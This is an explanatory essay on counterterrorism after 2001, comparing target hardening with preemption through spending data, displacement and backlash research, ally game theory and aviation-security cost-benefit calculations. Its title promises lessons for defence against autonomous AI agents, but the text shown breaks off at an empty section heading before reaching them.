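# Target hardening and preemption in counterterrorism after 2001, and what they suggest for defence against autonomous AI agents

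## Two ways to stop an attack: protecting targets and stopping plotters

Counterterrorism is the work governments do to prevent terrorist attacks and limit the harm when one succeeds. Much of it takes one of two forms. Target hardening means making a possible target harder to attack, or an attack on it less likely to succeed. Preemption means finding and stopping the attackers before they act, by arrest, disruption or force. Governments did both long before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States and its allies did far more of both afterwards. Officials and scholars have argued ever since about how to divide effort between the two.

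That morning, nineteen men sent by al-Qaeda, the Islamist network that Osama bin Laden led from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, listed the government's missed chances, which included both kinds of failure.

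American intelligence officers tracked two future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, then lost them in Bangkok. Nobody put the men on a watchlist at that point or told the FBI that one of them had an American visa. They flew to Los Angeles and lived in San Diego under their own names. In August 2001 officials arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after his request for fast-track training on large jets aroused suspicion at a Minnesota flight school, but no one connected his arrest with that summer's many warnings about al-Qaeda.

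The aircraft were also easy to take. All nineteen men passed the airport checkpoints, carrying small knives, box cutters and cans of Mace or pepper spray. A computer system had selected several of them for extra screening, but this meant only a closer look at their checked bags. Two of the hijackers were by then on a government watchlist, but the Federal Aviation Administration did not use it. Crews were trained not to confront hijackers, and the cockpit doors had not been reinforced. The Commission noted that the hijackers had to beat only one layer of security. It declined to say that any single step would have defeated the plot, because the plotters could have changed their plans.

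### Where each measure intervenes

Someone who intends to carry out an attack has to find helpers, obtain a weapon, reach the target and get past whatever protects it before they can harm anyone. Counterterrorism measures differ in which of these steps they interrupt.

An arrest usually comes early, while the plotters are still preparing, and it removes the people. Guarding a store of highly enriched uranium, the material for a simple nuclear bomb, leaves the people at large but denies them something they need. This is control at the source, which means securing a material or capability where someone makes or keeps it, so that attackers cannot get it. A locked cockpit door works much later, when the attacker is already on the aircraft. The last measure is to rehearse hospital staff for mass casualties, which cannot stop the attack but means that fewer of the wounded will die. This is resilience,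 the ability to keep working through an attack and recover after it. It made a difference at the Pentagon in 2001, where the 9/11 Commission judged the emergency response generally effective and credited a management system that local, state and federal responders in the region already shared.

Controlling dangerous materials at the source works only where the material is scarce. No government could have kept box cutters from the September 11 hijackers. Where it does work, it combines advantages of the two main approaches. Like protecting targets, it doesn't require knowing who the plotters are, and like stopping plotters, it protects every city that a bomb made from the material might have reached.

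Defenders can also place several measures in sequence, any one of which may stop an attack. Security planners call this layered defence.

### What the defender has to know

The main strength of hardening is that it works even against attackers no agency has identified. A reinforced aircraft door can stop an unknown hijacker, but it protects only that aircraft and not other targets, such as railway stations. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) examines this limitation with a formal model of a defender on a fixed budget. In the simplest version, money spent guarding one site has no effect on any other. Powell then lets the defender also spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites if they succeed.

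Stopping plotters is demanding because it depends on knowing who and where they are. Three times in 1998 and 1999, American officials thought their intelligence on bin Laden was good enough to plan a strike to kill him. Each time, senior policymakers decided it was not good enough to justify the risks, and the strike did not go ahead.

The same contrast appears among domestic programmes. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, compared the FBI's counterterrorism work with full-body scanners at airports. The scanners address hijacking and bombs hidden on a passenger's body, while FBI agents can work on any terrorist threat and be reassigned as threats change. Mueller and Stewart saw this flexibility as a reason to prefer the FBI. Attackers can respond to both approaches, however. They may move to a softer target (displacement), and arrests or air strikes may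 win them recruits (backlash).

Some measures, such as border checkpoints, can both protect targets and stop plotters. An officer who searches every car for explosives protects the country behind the border and needs no information about the driver, while another who compares passports with a watchlist is looking for particular people. A checkpoint served both purposes in December 1999, when a US customs agent at the Canadian border ended a plot to attack Los Angeles International Airport by arresting Ahmed Ressam, who was smuggling in explosives for it.

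### Three meanings of "preemption"

In police and intelligence work, preempting an attack means stopping a plot. The Department of Defense used the word this way in 2004, when it separated "antiterrorism", defensive measures to reduce vulnerability, from "counterterrorism", offensive measures to deter, preempt and resolve a terrorist act. Preemption is aimed at particular people. If the state arrests them instead of killing them in a strike, a court can test the evidence and release them if the evidence is wrong.

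Preemption has a narrower sense in the law of war, where it means attacking an enemy who is about to attack. Its defenders justify it as self-defence begun slightly early. The evidence must be of an attack in preparation, such as troops moving into position, and lawyers dispute how close that attack must be to count as imminent.

A preventive war is begun to remove a threat that may arise later. The other government need not be preparing an attack, so the case for war rests on a forecast of what it will be able and willing to do. Politicians often call such wars preemptive, a word with better legal standing. The American security strategy of September 2002 had already blurred the distinction between preventive and preemptive war. According to the Stimson Center's *Counterterrorism Spending*, the strategy was directed at any terrorist or state sponsor of terrorism that attempted to gain or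 use weapons of mass destruction. A government trying to gain such a weapon may be years away from using it, if it ever would.

### Who received which task

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two months after the attacks to take over screening of airline passengers and bags. In 2003 the agency became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 existing agencies and took charge of border security and of coordinating the protection of infrastructure. The FBI, which had focused on prosecution, made preventing terrorism its top priority. Intelligence agencies pursued al-Qaeda abroad, and the armed forces overthrew the Taliban government that had sheltered it in Afghanistan. Brookings (2006) attributed much of the improvement in Americans' safety to operations overseas, and listed hardened cockpit doors and the screening of all luggage among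 the gains at home.

The agencies' names are an imperfect guide to how they divided the work. The Pentagon, for example, accounted for the largest share of the 2013 budget request for protecting critical infrastructure inside the United States, with $15.3 billion of the $23.9 billion, mostly for the security of its own personnel and bases.

### What each approach has cost

No official account separates spending on hardening from spending on preemption. The closest is a breakdown by the Congressional Budget Office. Its report *The Proposed Homeland Security Budget for 2013* (2012) divided a request of $68.9 billion by purpose, with 48 per cent to prevent and disrupt attacks, 43 per cent to protect people and infrastructure, and 9 per cent to respond and recover. The first two categories do not correspond to preemption and hardening. According to the White House budget office's *Homeland Security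 Funding Analysis*, "prevent and disrupt" includes screening airline passengers and patrolling coasts and borders, and much of this is hardening.

In 2018, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, published a more detailed breakdown of all federal homeland security spending from 2002 to 2017. The last column of the table below matches each purpose to the approach it most resembles.

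| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share | Nearest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border and transportation security | 379 | 39% | Hardening and preemption together |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | 314 | 32% | Hardening |
| Emergency preparedness and response | 102 | 10% | Resilience |
| Defence against catastrophic threats | 94 | 10% | Hardening and resilience |
| Domestic counterterrorism | 79 | 8% | Preemption |
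| Intelligence and warning | 10 | 1% | Preemption |

On this reading, hardening inside the United States cost much more than investigation and domestic intelligence, which took about 9 per cent of the money. Infrastructure protection alone took more than three times as much.

Abroad the balance was reversed. The Stimson group put all counterterrorism spending for those years at $2.8 trillion, of which 60 per cent, or $1.7 trillion, was emergency and war funding for the Pentagon. If the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria count as preemption, it cost far more than everything spent at home. But much of that money was only loosely connected to stopping terrorists, because the campaigns grew into long fights against insurgents, and Congress and the Pentagon labelled some ordinary military spending as war funding to avoid budget limits.

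Most intelligence spending on counterterrorism is missing from the homeland security totals, which exclude most intelligence collected abroad. In *DNI Releases Budget Figure for 2013 National Intelligence Program* (2013), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gave the total intelligence budget for 2013 as $52.7 billion, which automatic cuts reduced to $49.0 billion. The Press Herald reported from a leaked copy of that year's budget request that counterterrorism took one-third of spending, which would be roughly $17 billion.

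In the most widely discussed estimate of domestic counterterrorism spending, Mueller and Stewart found that the United States spent about $25 billion a year before the 2001 attacks and had added another $75 billion a year by 2010. Federal agencies accounted for $50 billion of the increase, and state and local governments for $10 billion. The remaining $15 billion is their own estimate of how much of the increase in intelligence spending went to protecting the country at home.

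They called the $75 billion very conservative. It leaves out the wars, about $10 billion a year of private spending, and costs that appear in no budget. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, had estimated some of these costs for 2009: $10 billion for passengers' time in airport queues, $4 billion for terrorism insurance, $3 billion for extra road deaths among people who drove to avoid airport delays, and $30 billion for wider losses to the economy and consumers. Adding these and the private spending brings the yearly increase to $132 billion. They judged even $75 billion too much for the risk it removed.

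Later totals are bigger mainly because they include more. *U.S. Federal Budget*, from Brown University's Costs of War project, puts the cost of the post-2001 wars at $8 trillion through 2022, including $2.2 trillion for veterans' care over the coming decades and more than $1 trillion in interest. Savell, the project's director, still used that estimate in *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11* (September 2026). It includes $1.1 trillion for homeland security, which overstates the cost of counterterrorism because it matches the project's figure for everything the Department of Homeland Security has spent. Much of the department's money goes to immigration enforcement, customs and disaster relief, as The Center Square's *25 years after 9/11* (2026) pointed out, and CBO classed only 60 per cent of the department's 2013 budget request as homeland security. For domestic spending alone,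 the Stimson Center's figure of $979 billion over sixteen years is the better guide.

### Why success is hard to measure

Between the September 2001 attacks and the Stimson group's report, jihadist attacks killed about 100 people in the United States, or six a year. Some analysts take the low number as proof that the country overspent on a small threat, and others take it as proof that the spending worked. The group declined to choose between these views.

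Large attacks are so rare that a quiet period is weak evidence of whether new security measures work. Suppose that, without such measures, an attack on the scale of September 2001 would happen once every thirty years on average. The probability of a decade without one would be about 72 per cent. If the measures halved the danger, that probability would rise only to about 85 per cent. A National Research Council committee ran into the same difficulty in 2010. It praised the Department of Homeland Security's analysis of natural hazards, for which there are extensive data, but found none of the department's methods for analysing terrorism risk adequate for making decisions.

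Deterrence is even harder to observe, because a person who thinks about an attack and gives up seldom leaves a record. Mueller and Stewart found some evidence of it in the United States, where plotters with military targets typically picked recruiting offices in cities over well-guarded bases. But those plotters had switched targets rather than given up. Mueller and Stewart also observed that there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new security was in place, so it cannot explain the early calm. This is stronger evidence against the effect of checkpoints than against that of the offensive overseas, since American forces were fighting in Afghanistan within a month.

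That leaves the plots that the authorities say they foiled. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases in the twelve years after the September 11 attacks in which Islamists planned or carried out violence inside the United States, killing 19 people. The plans ranged from a grenade in a shopping-mall bin to the destruction of the Brooklyn Bridge, which was well beyond the plotter's means. Counting each foiled plot as a disaster averted assumes that the plotter would have gone ahead and succeeded. The government also can't take credit for every failed attack. Passengers overpowered the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009.

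Officials have often said that they secretly stopped many plots that are missing from the public record. Some evidence supports this. By one FBI estimate, only a quarter of terrorism cases lead to terrorism charges, and prosecutors use simpler offences for the rest. Yet none of the suspects who served short sentences on such charges and went free in the United States later appeared among the 54 cases. When Dana Priest of the Washington Post asked agencies for examples of secret successes, even in general terms, she received none. The agencies that hold the evidence also depend on it for their budgets, and Mueller and Stewart cite a 2013 audit that found a Justice Department office had overstated its terrorism convictions.

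Better accounts would show what the money bought, though not how many attacks it prevented. Instead, the records have become less complete. In 2017 Congress replaced the yearly report on government-wide homeland security spending, the source of most of the figures above, with one on cybersecurity.

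## How attackers and allies react to each approach

In January 1973, airports in the United States and elsewhere began screening passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell steeply. Over the next three years, terrorists took many more hostages by kidnapping people, occupying buildings and seizing buses, trains and boats. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) uses the episode to illustrate displacement, an attacker's shift to another target, place or method after defenders protect one. Kidnapping was an obvious substitute for hijacking because hostages can bring a group ransom, the release of prisoners and press coverage whether it holds them on an aircraft or in a building.

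The original estimates come from Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by type, in a statistical model where the count for one type could depend on recent counts of the others. They tested whether the counts shifted after a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose.

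Fortifying embassies also displaced attacks. The United States fortified its embassies in October 1976 and again in October 1985. In the long run there were fewer sieges but more assassinations, because attackers went after diplomats outside the compounds. Displacement can also increase casualties. In the 1970s kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings, so the metal detectors may have moved terrorists towards a deadlier method.

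Some hijackers could not have achieved their aim with another kind of attack. Many of those who seized American domestic flights in the early 1980s wanted asylum in Cuba, and a kidnapping would not have taken them there. They found ways past the metal detectors. Some threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid that they said was flammable, and other hijackers of the period smuggled plastic guns on board.

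### Does displacement cancel the gain?

The best evidence that hardening one target can shift attacks to others comes from airport metal detectors. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention methods, reports a review in which Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. On average, the new security reduced hijackings by about 6 per measurement period and increased other attacks by about 6.8. When the reviewers counted all attacks together, they found no statistically significant effect.

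These results do not show that the detectors achieved nothing. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are closer to one repeated test than to five separate tests. They also compare the years before and after 1973, and kidnapping may have become more common in the mid-1970s for reasons unrelated to airports. Counting incidents also gives a kidnapping the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner.

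Attackers might also stay with the hardened target and use more force. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) describes how the criminologists Henda Hsu and David McDowall tested this. They examined attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001 to see whether better protection led to more attacks that killed or injured someone other than the terrorists. They found that attacks on the hardened targets did not become deadlier, but this doesn't rule out more casualties elsewhere.

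Suicide attacks are a possible exception. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which covers attacks around the world from 1970 to 2016, found that militants use them more often against hard targets than against soft ones, and succeed more often when they do. This suggests that some groups change method instead of target. In *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, Sandler (2003) argued that lowering the chance of success does not influence suicide attackers or the leaders who send them, so governments must capture or kill the attackers. But a barrier can stop a bomber even if it doesn't deter him. Sandler also suggested that leaders choose capable recruits so that missions succeed, which implies that leaders do care about the chance of success.

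Protection in the United States improved so much after September 2001 that any displacement of attacks to American targets overseas should have been easy to see. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, looked for it in attacks between 1994 and 2013. Displacement would have meant more attacks on American targets overseas as those inside the country fell, but both fell. Hsu and colleagues explained that most groups hostile to the United States are absorbed in local conflicts, and few can mount operations in distant countries. Groups that were never likely to attack inside the United States had no plans to redirect when its defences improved.

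The finding is evidence against displacement from American soil to American targets abroad, but it can't show that hardening caused the fall in attacks. The United States was pursuing al-Qaeda overseas in the same years, and preemption could have reduced attacks in both places. Attacks on American targets abroad also became more likely to kill, so the harm fell by less than the number of attacks. Displacement may also have occurred between countries, since Bandyopadhyay and Sandler cite evidence that terrorism shifted from rich countries to poorer ones after the security improvements of 2001.

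Criminologists have studied the question more thoroughly, because burglary and car theft are common enough to measure. They compare the protected area with a similar area that received no new protection, and then make the same comparison for the streets around the protected area. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, calculated the effect as

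(crimes before in the area studied × crimes after in the comparison area) ÷ (crimes after in the area studied × crimes before in the comparison area).

A result above 1 means that the area did better than the comparison area. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected streets and from 100 to 90 in the comparison area. The result for the protected streets is 1.5. If burglaries in the surrounding, unprotected streets fall only from 100 to 95, their result is about 0.95, which suggests that some burglars moved there. If burglaries there fall to 80, the result is about 1.13, and those streets have benefited too, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. It can happen when offenders don't know how far the new protection extends, or decide that the whole neighbourhood is no longer worth the effort.

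*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, alarms and street closures. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the 574 observations in those evaluations, and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent. Only 13 studies had enough data to measure the size of the effect, and in those the displaced crime was usually less than the crime prevented. Bowers and colleagues found much the same across 16 studies of intensive policing in small areas. Crime fell significantly in the policed areas, and the surrounding areas showed no significant change, with a slight tendency to improve.

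These reviews show that displacement need not cancel the gain, at least for ordinary crime. Their findings apply less well to terrorism, because they measured displaced crime mainly in neighbouring streets. A terrorist group that abandons an attack on an embassy may strike in another country or turn to assassination, and a survey of nearby buildings would miss both.

Even complete displacement can leave the public better off if attackers move to something less harmful. Few substitutes could kill as many people as an airliner flown into a skyscraper. In the 1970s, however, attackers shifted from hijacking to kidnapping, which was more harmful.

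### Backlash

Hardening leaves a group with the same people, money and weapons to use elsewhere. Preemption is meant to reduce those resources, but it can also increase them if it provokes a backlash. Other groups, sympathisers among the public or a state sponsor may respond by joining the attackers, supporting them or carrying out attacks.

The clearest measured reaction followed the American air raid on Libya in April 1986. On 5 April, a bomb at La Belle, a discotheque in West Berlin, had killed and injured American service personnel. The United States held Libya responsible and bombed the compound of its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, using aircraft launched from bases in Britain. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, terrorist attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for about three months, then returned to their earlier average in about a year. The rise in attacks on British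 interests is good evidence that the raid was the cause, since the use of the bases had tied Britain to the raid.

The backlash was brief. Enders and Sandler assessed the raid together with two 1984 laws, as parts of the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, and found no noticeable long-term reduction in attacks on American interests. Other researchers found that attacks also rose briefly after Israeli raids in reprisal for Palestinian attacks.

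Economists who study terrorism usually group such raids with arrests and the infiltration of groups, because all act on the terrorists rather than on their targets. That category is too broad for judging backlash, because the raid on Libya was a public reprisal against a government, while a quiet arrest probably gives sympathisers much less to react to. The effect of targeted killings on recruitment is a separate dispute.

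### Why allies may harden too much

When one group threatens several countries, each government's choice affects the others. Hardening in one country may divert attackers to its neighbours, while a raid or arrest that weakens the group makes all its targets safer. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, argued that governments therefore harden too much and preempt too little. A government keeps most of the benefit of hardening, and some of the harm falls on others. Preemption benefits every target but burdens only the government that carries it out, so each has a reason to wait for another to act.

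Sandler's 2003 paper gives an example with two countries and payoffs in arbitrary units. A country that hardens its targets gains 6, but each country loses 4 as a result. The country that hardens loses 4 through the expense and the risk that diverted attackers will hit its citizens abroad, while the other loses 4 through attacks diverted there. A country that preempts loses 6, and each country gains 4 from its action.

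| | Hardening | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country acts | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only A acts | A gets 2, B gets −4 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| Both act | −2 each | 2 each |

If B hardens, A gets −2 by hardening too (6 − 4 − 4) and −4 by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A gets 2 by hardening and 0 by doing nothing. A is better off hardening in either case, and so is B. Both therefore harden and get −2 each, although each would have got 0 if neither had hardened. Sandler compared this to an arms race, in which countries spend more without becoming safer.

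With preemption, the same reasoning leads both countries to do nothing. If B preempts, A gets 4 by waiting and only 2 by also preempting (4 + 4 − 6). If B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and −2 by preempting alone. Neither acts, so each misses the 2 it would have got if both had preempted. Game theorists call both situations Prisoners' Dilemmas because each country has a best choice whatever the other does, but when both make that choice, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

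If governments can use either approach or both, and the effects add up, each country hardens without preempting and gets −2. If both preempted without hardening, each would get 2. Hardening raises a country's own payoff by 2 but lowers the two countries' combined payoff by 2, and preemption has the opposite effects. The gap widens with more countries. With three, each gets −6 if all harden and 6 if all preempt.

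Partial cooperation between allies may not help. Sandler pointed out that allies often share intelligence without coordinating their defences. A government that learns it is a terrorist group's preferred target then has more reason to harden its defences, which can divert the attack to an ally.

### When the argument fails

A country that suffers most of the attacks gains more from preemption, which can change the outcome. If A's own preemption is worth 8 to it instead of 4, A gains 2 by acting alone, and B gets 4 for doing nothing. Arce and Sandler recognised that a government can stop relying on defence when terrorists concentrate on it. The United States has long been in that position. In the State Department figures that Sandler used, 219 of the 348 international terrorist attacks in 2001 were against American interests. The United States went on to spend trillions of dollars on military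 action abroad, which suggests that it was not waiting for its allies to act.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009), in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, criticised Arce and Sandler's model because neither policy affects the choice of the other in it. In their own model, two countries first decide how much to preempt and then how much to harden against the remaining threat. The country that preempts is likely to be the one with more people and property abroad and higher defence costs, for example because it has long borders and many points of entry. It may preempt even if the other country could do so more cheaply, because a smaller threat saves it more on defence. Preemption still falls short of the best level for the two countries together, because the one that preempts ignores the benefit to its ally.

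Hardening can also help other countries, and governments may then do too little of it. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global Terrorism*, found that countries harden too much when they care only about damage at home, but too little when terrorism threatens people and property across borders. In Greece, for example, the November 17 group mainly attacked American, NATO and other foreign targets, so much of the benefit of better protection would have gone to foreigners. By Sandler's account, the group carried out 146 attacks and killed 22 people before police made their first arrests in 2002, after a bomb went off by accident.

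Backlash is a more serious problem for the case for preemption. Suppose that in the two-country example each act of preemption provokes attacks that reduce each country's payoff by 1. The benefit to each falls from 4 to 3, so joint preemption gives each country 0 (3 + 3 − 6), no better than doing nothing. If the attacks reduce each country's payoff by 2, joint preemption gives −2, the same as joint hardening. Sandler and Siqueira concluded that governments always preempt too little, but in their model preemption always benefits other countries. If a powerful country's raids provoke attacks on its neighbours, it may preempt too much. Allies have another reason to stay out when the backlash falls on those who helped, as it did on Britain in 1986.

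Public fear may also affect how much preemption is rational. *Deterrence, preemption and panic* counts this fear as part of the damage from terrorism and identifies conditions in which it is rational to respond to more attacks with more preemption.

The conflict between allies disappears when a single government faces a domestic group. That government suffers any attack it diverts from one of its cities to another, and its own citizens benefit from an arrest. Sandler and Siqueira (2008) observed in *Games and Terrorism* that states often combine the two approaches against domestic terrorism, and gave France's break-up of Direct Action as an example. Most terrorism is domestic. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler counted more than 12 domestic attacks for every international one between 2005 and 2020, compared with just over 3 between 1970 and 2000.

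## Aviation security: cockpit doors, screening and air marshals

To repeat the attacks of September 2001, hijackers would have to board an airliner, overcome the people in the cabin and take the controls. The airport checkpoint was the only real obstacle then, and the United States has since added others at each step.

The TSA lists 21 layers of security. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) selected the layers that could stop a hijacking like those of 2001 and sorted them by the stage at which they apply. They added one layer missing from the TSA's list, a secondary barrier in front of the cockpit door.

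| Step | Measures that could stop it |
|---|---|
| Boarding | Eleven layers, including intelligence, border checks, no-fly lists, vetting of crew, document checks and checkpoint screening |
| Hijacking the aircraft | Passengers, flight crew, air marshals, other armed officers who happen to be aboard |
| Taking the controls | Hardened cockpit doors, armed pilots, secondary barriers |

Intelligence and no-fly lists are preemption, and most of the other measures are hardening.

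The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines serving the United States to fit hardened cockpit doors by 2003. The doors resist forced entry and small-arms fire, and each cost $30,000 to $50,000. On many flights, pilots have to open the door to use the toilet, collect a meal or take a rest. To protect the cockpit while the door is open, the crew first closes a secondary barrier, a light gate between the cabin and the cockpit door.

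Air marshals are armed federal officers who travel among the passengers. The United States had 33 of them before the attacks and between 2,500 and 4,000 a decade later. Outside estimates put them on fewer than 5 per cent of flights, though a former director of the service insisted that the share was higher. Armed pilots, who volunteer through the Federal Flight Deck Officer programme that began in 2003, cover about five times as many flights as air marshals do.

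After 2001, passengers became more willing to resist hijackers, without any programme to encourage it. Most earlier hijackings had ended peacefully or with few deaths, so people on board had good reason to cooperate. Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* describes an example of the change from 2003, when a man with two wooden stakes tried to enter the cockpit of a Qantas flight in Australia and stabbed two flight attendants before crew and passengers stopped him.

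### How the layers combine

A plot succeeds only if every layer fails to stop it. If the layers work independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. So

chance of stopping the plot = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance that the first layer stops it, p₂ the chance that the second does, and so on.

Many weak layers of security can together stop most hijackings. Stewart and Mueller assumed that each of the eleven pre-boarding layers had only a 10 per cent chance of stopping a team of hijackers, but combined they would stop 69 per cent of teams (1 − 0.9¹¹). Of every 100 teams, 31 would get on board. The 2013 paper also assumes that passengers have a 5 per cent chance of stopping a team, flight crew 10 per cent, and police officers who happen to be aboard 1 per cent. About 27 teams would then reach the cockpit door, which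 would stop three-quarters of them, leaving about 7 to reach the controls. On these assumptions, the system stops 93 per cent of attempts, without counting air marshals, armed pilots or secondary barriers.

Stewart and Mueller chose 10 per cent as a pessimistic figure for the checkpoint's chance of catching a hijacker. Other researchers have put it at about 50 per cent, or even 75 to 85 per cent. But in 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had passed only 3 of 70 covert tests by Department of Homeland Security investigators, or about 4 per cent. The testers knew the system and did not risk prison, so real hijackers would probably be caught more often, but the result makes the higher estimates hard to accept. Lowering the checkpoint's chance from 10 to 4 per cent only reduces the share of teams stopped before boarding from 69 to 67 per cent, because ten other layers remain.

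The formula's least reliable assumption is that the layers are independent. Two layers that each stop half of all plots will together stop 75 per cent if they are independent, but only 50 per cent if both stop the clumsy plots and miss the skilled ones. Real layers can share weaknesses in this way, since a well-trained team is more likely than a clumsy one to get past the screeners, the crew and the passengers. A pilot who turns attacker gets past all the boarding layers and is already behind the cockpit door.

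The formula also understates the protection when layers strengthen each other. Stewart and Mueller point out that a marshal is more likely to win a fight if screening keeps guns off the aircraft. Layers can weaken each other too, since passengers who believe a marshal is aboard may wait for him to act.

### What a measure must prevent to pay for itself

Stewart and Mueller calculate the yearly value of a security measure as

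net benefit = attack probability × loss × risk reduction − cost

The loss covers deaths, damage and economic disruption from a successful attack. The risk reduction is the amount that the measure adds to the chance of stopping one. Nobody knows the attack probability, so Stewart and Mueller asked how high it would have to be for the measure to be worth its cost. Setting the net benefit to zero gives

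break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × risk reduction)

Officials can then judge whether the real danger is above or below that figure.

At $30,000 each, secondary barriers for about 6,000 American airliners would cost $180 million. The paper rounds this up to $200 million and spreads it over an aircraft's 20-year life, which comes to $13.5 million a year. It assumes that the barrier works as well as the hardened door and stops 75 per cent of the hijackers who get that far. The number of hijacking teams in every 100 that reach the controls then falls from about 7 to fewer than 2, a risk reduction of 5 percentage points.

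To estimate the loss from an attack, Stewart and Mueller started with the September 2001 attacks, which cost up to $200 billion. They attributed most of that to the two aircraft that hit the World Trade Center, or $100 billion for each. An attack like the one on the Pentagon might cost $10 billion, and they used $50 billion as a reasonable average. The break-even probability is $13.5 million ÷ ($50 billion × 0.05), or about 0.5 per cent a year. The barrier is therefore worth its cost if an otherwise successful attack would happen more often than about once every 200 years.

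| Measure | Yearly cost | Risk reduction | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 points | 0.5% a year |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | 2% a year |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 attacks a year |
| Barriers, twice the armed pilots, a quarter of the marshals | $357.5 million | 6 points | 12% a year |

The risk reductions are shares of all attempts, so an "otherwise successful" attack must mean one that would succeed without any security. Marshals would justify their cost only if there were more than two serious attempts a year, though these would not have to be repeats of September 2001. The threshold is lower for attacks that would get past every other layer. The paper assumes that marshals would stop 10 per cent of those, so they would break even at about one such attack every four years ($1.2 billion ÷ ($50 billion ×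 0.10) = 0.24 a year), but the United States has had none since 2001.

The estimate for marshals is generous in two ways. It assumes they are on 10 per cent of the flights that hijackers choose, twice the usual estimate of their coverage, and it rounds a risk reduction of 0.6 percentage points up to 1. Without the rounding, marshals would need four hijacking attempts a year.

Air marshals are worth less once the cheaper measures are in place. With barriers on every aircraft and twice as many armed pilots, keeping a quarter of the marshals is enough to reduce risk by 5.8 points. Keeping the other three-quarters costs $900 million a year and raises the reduction to 5.9 points.

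In the earlier paper, which counted only the cost of each life saved, doors also did better than marshals. Hardened doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and marshals $180 million, while American regulators typically accept between $1 million and $10 million. Full-body scanners also did badly in a separate study by Stewart and Mueller, which found that there would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year before one could be 90 per cent certain that the scanners were worth their cost.

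### Objections to the calculation

A future attack might cost far more than $50 billion. Stewart and Mueller tested losses of up to $200 billion, the cost of all four hijackings in 2001. Even with that loss and a risk reduction of 2 percentage points, marshals would break even only if there were an attempt about every three years. Secondary barriers would break even at a 4.5 per cent annual chance of an attempt, even if the loss were only $10 billion and they reduced risk by only 3 percentage points.

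Some people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they insure a house. Stewart and Mueller reply that a government can absorb losses that would ruin a household, and that the White House budget office tells agencies to use averages.

Security might also be worth paying for because it calms the public. That argument is weak for marshals and armed pilots, whom passengers usually cannot identify. Visible measures could reassure people more, but Stewart and Mueller (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security*, cite evidence that visible security can also increase fear, and suggest that anxiety and delay keep some people from flying.

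Deterrence is harder to dismiss, because marshals may have discouraged hijackers who were never discovered. To allow for this, the 2013 paper tests a case in which marshals have a 25 per cent chance of stopping or deterring an attack. This raises their risk reduction to 1.7 percentage points, but there would still have to be more than one attempt a year for them to break even. To match the barrier's 5 points, they would have to stop or deter three-quarters of the hijackers missed by every other layer, although they are on perhaps one flight in twenty. They would then break even at about one attempt every two years.

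Most of the inputs are educated guesses. Stewart and Mueller varied them, for example by halving the effectiveness of the doors or assuming that passengers and crew never stop anyone, and the risk reduction from marshals never rose above 2 percentage points. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than any single threshold, because the attack probability and the loss are the same for every measure and so don't affect the ranking. Each percentage point of risk reduction costs about $3 million a year with barriers, $11 million with armed pilots and $1.2 billion with marshals. The guesses would have to be wrong by a factor of about a hundred for marshals to be as cost-effective as armed pilots.

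However, the comparison covers only hijackings, and marshals can also respond to other threats and switch flights at short notice. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) estimated large net benefits from a project on assigning marshals to international flights. This supports careful scheduling, but it does not show that the whole service is worth its cost.

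The hardest objection to answer is that the attack probability depends on the defence. Hijackings may be rare because hijackers expect to fail, and attempts might increase if the government removed a layer. An official who compares the break-even probability with today's low rate of attempts could therefore cut a measure that was working. Stewart and Mueller accept that terrorists may adapt and that their results describe only present conditions, but add that many terrorists plan poorly and adapt badly. Even so, the method is safer for deciding whether to add a layer than whether to remove one. It also leaves out displacement. If hijackers turn to other targets, as they did after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, part of the benefit is lost.

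### The costs of hardening itself

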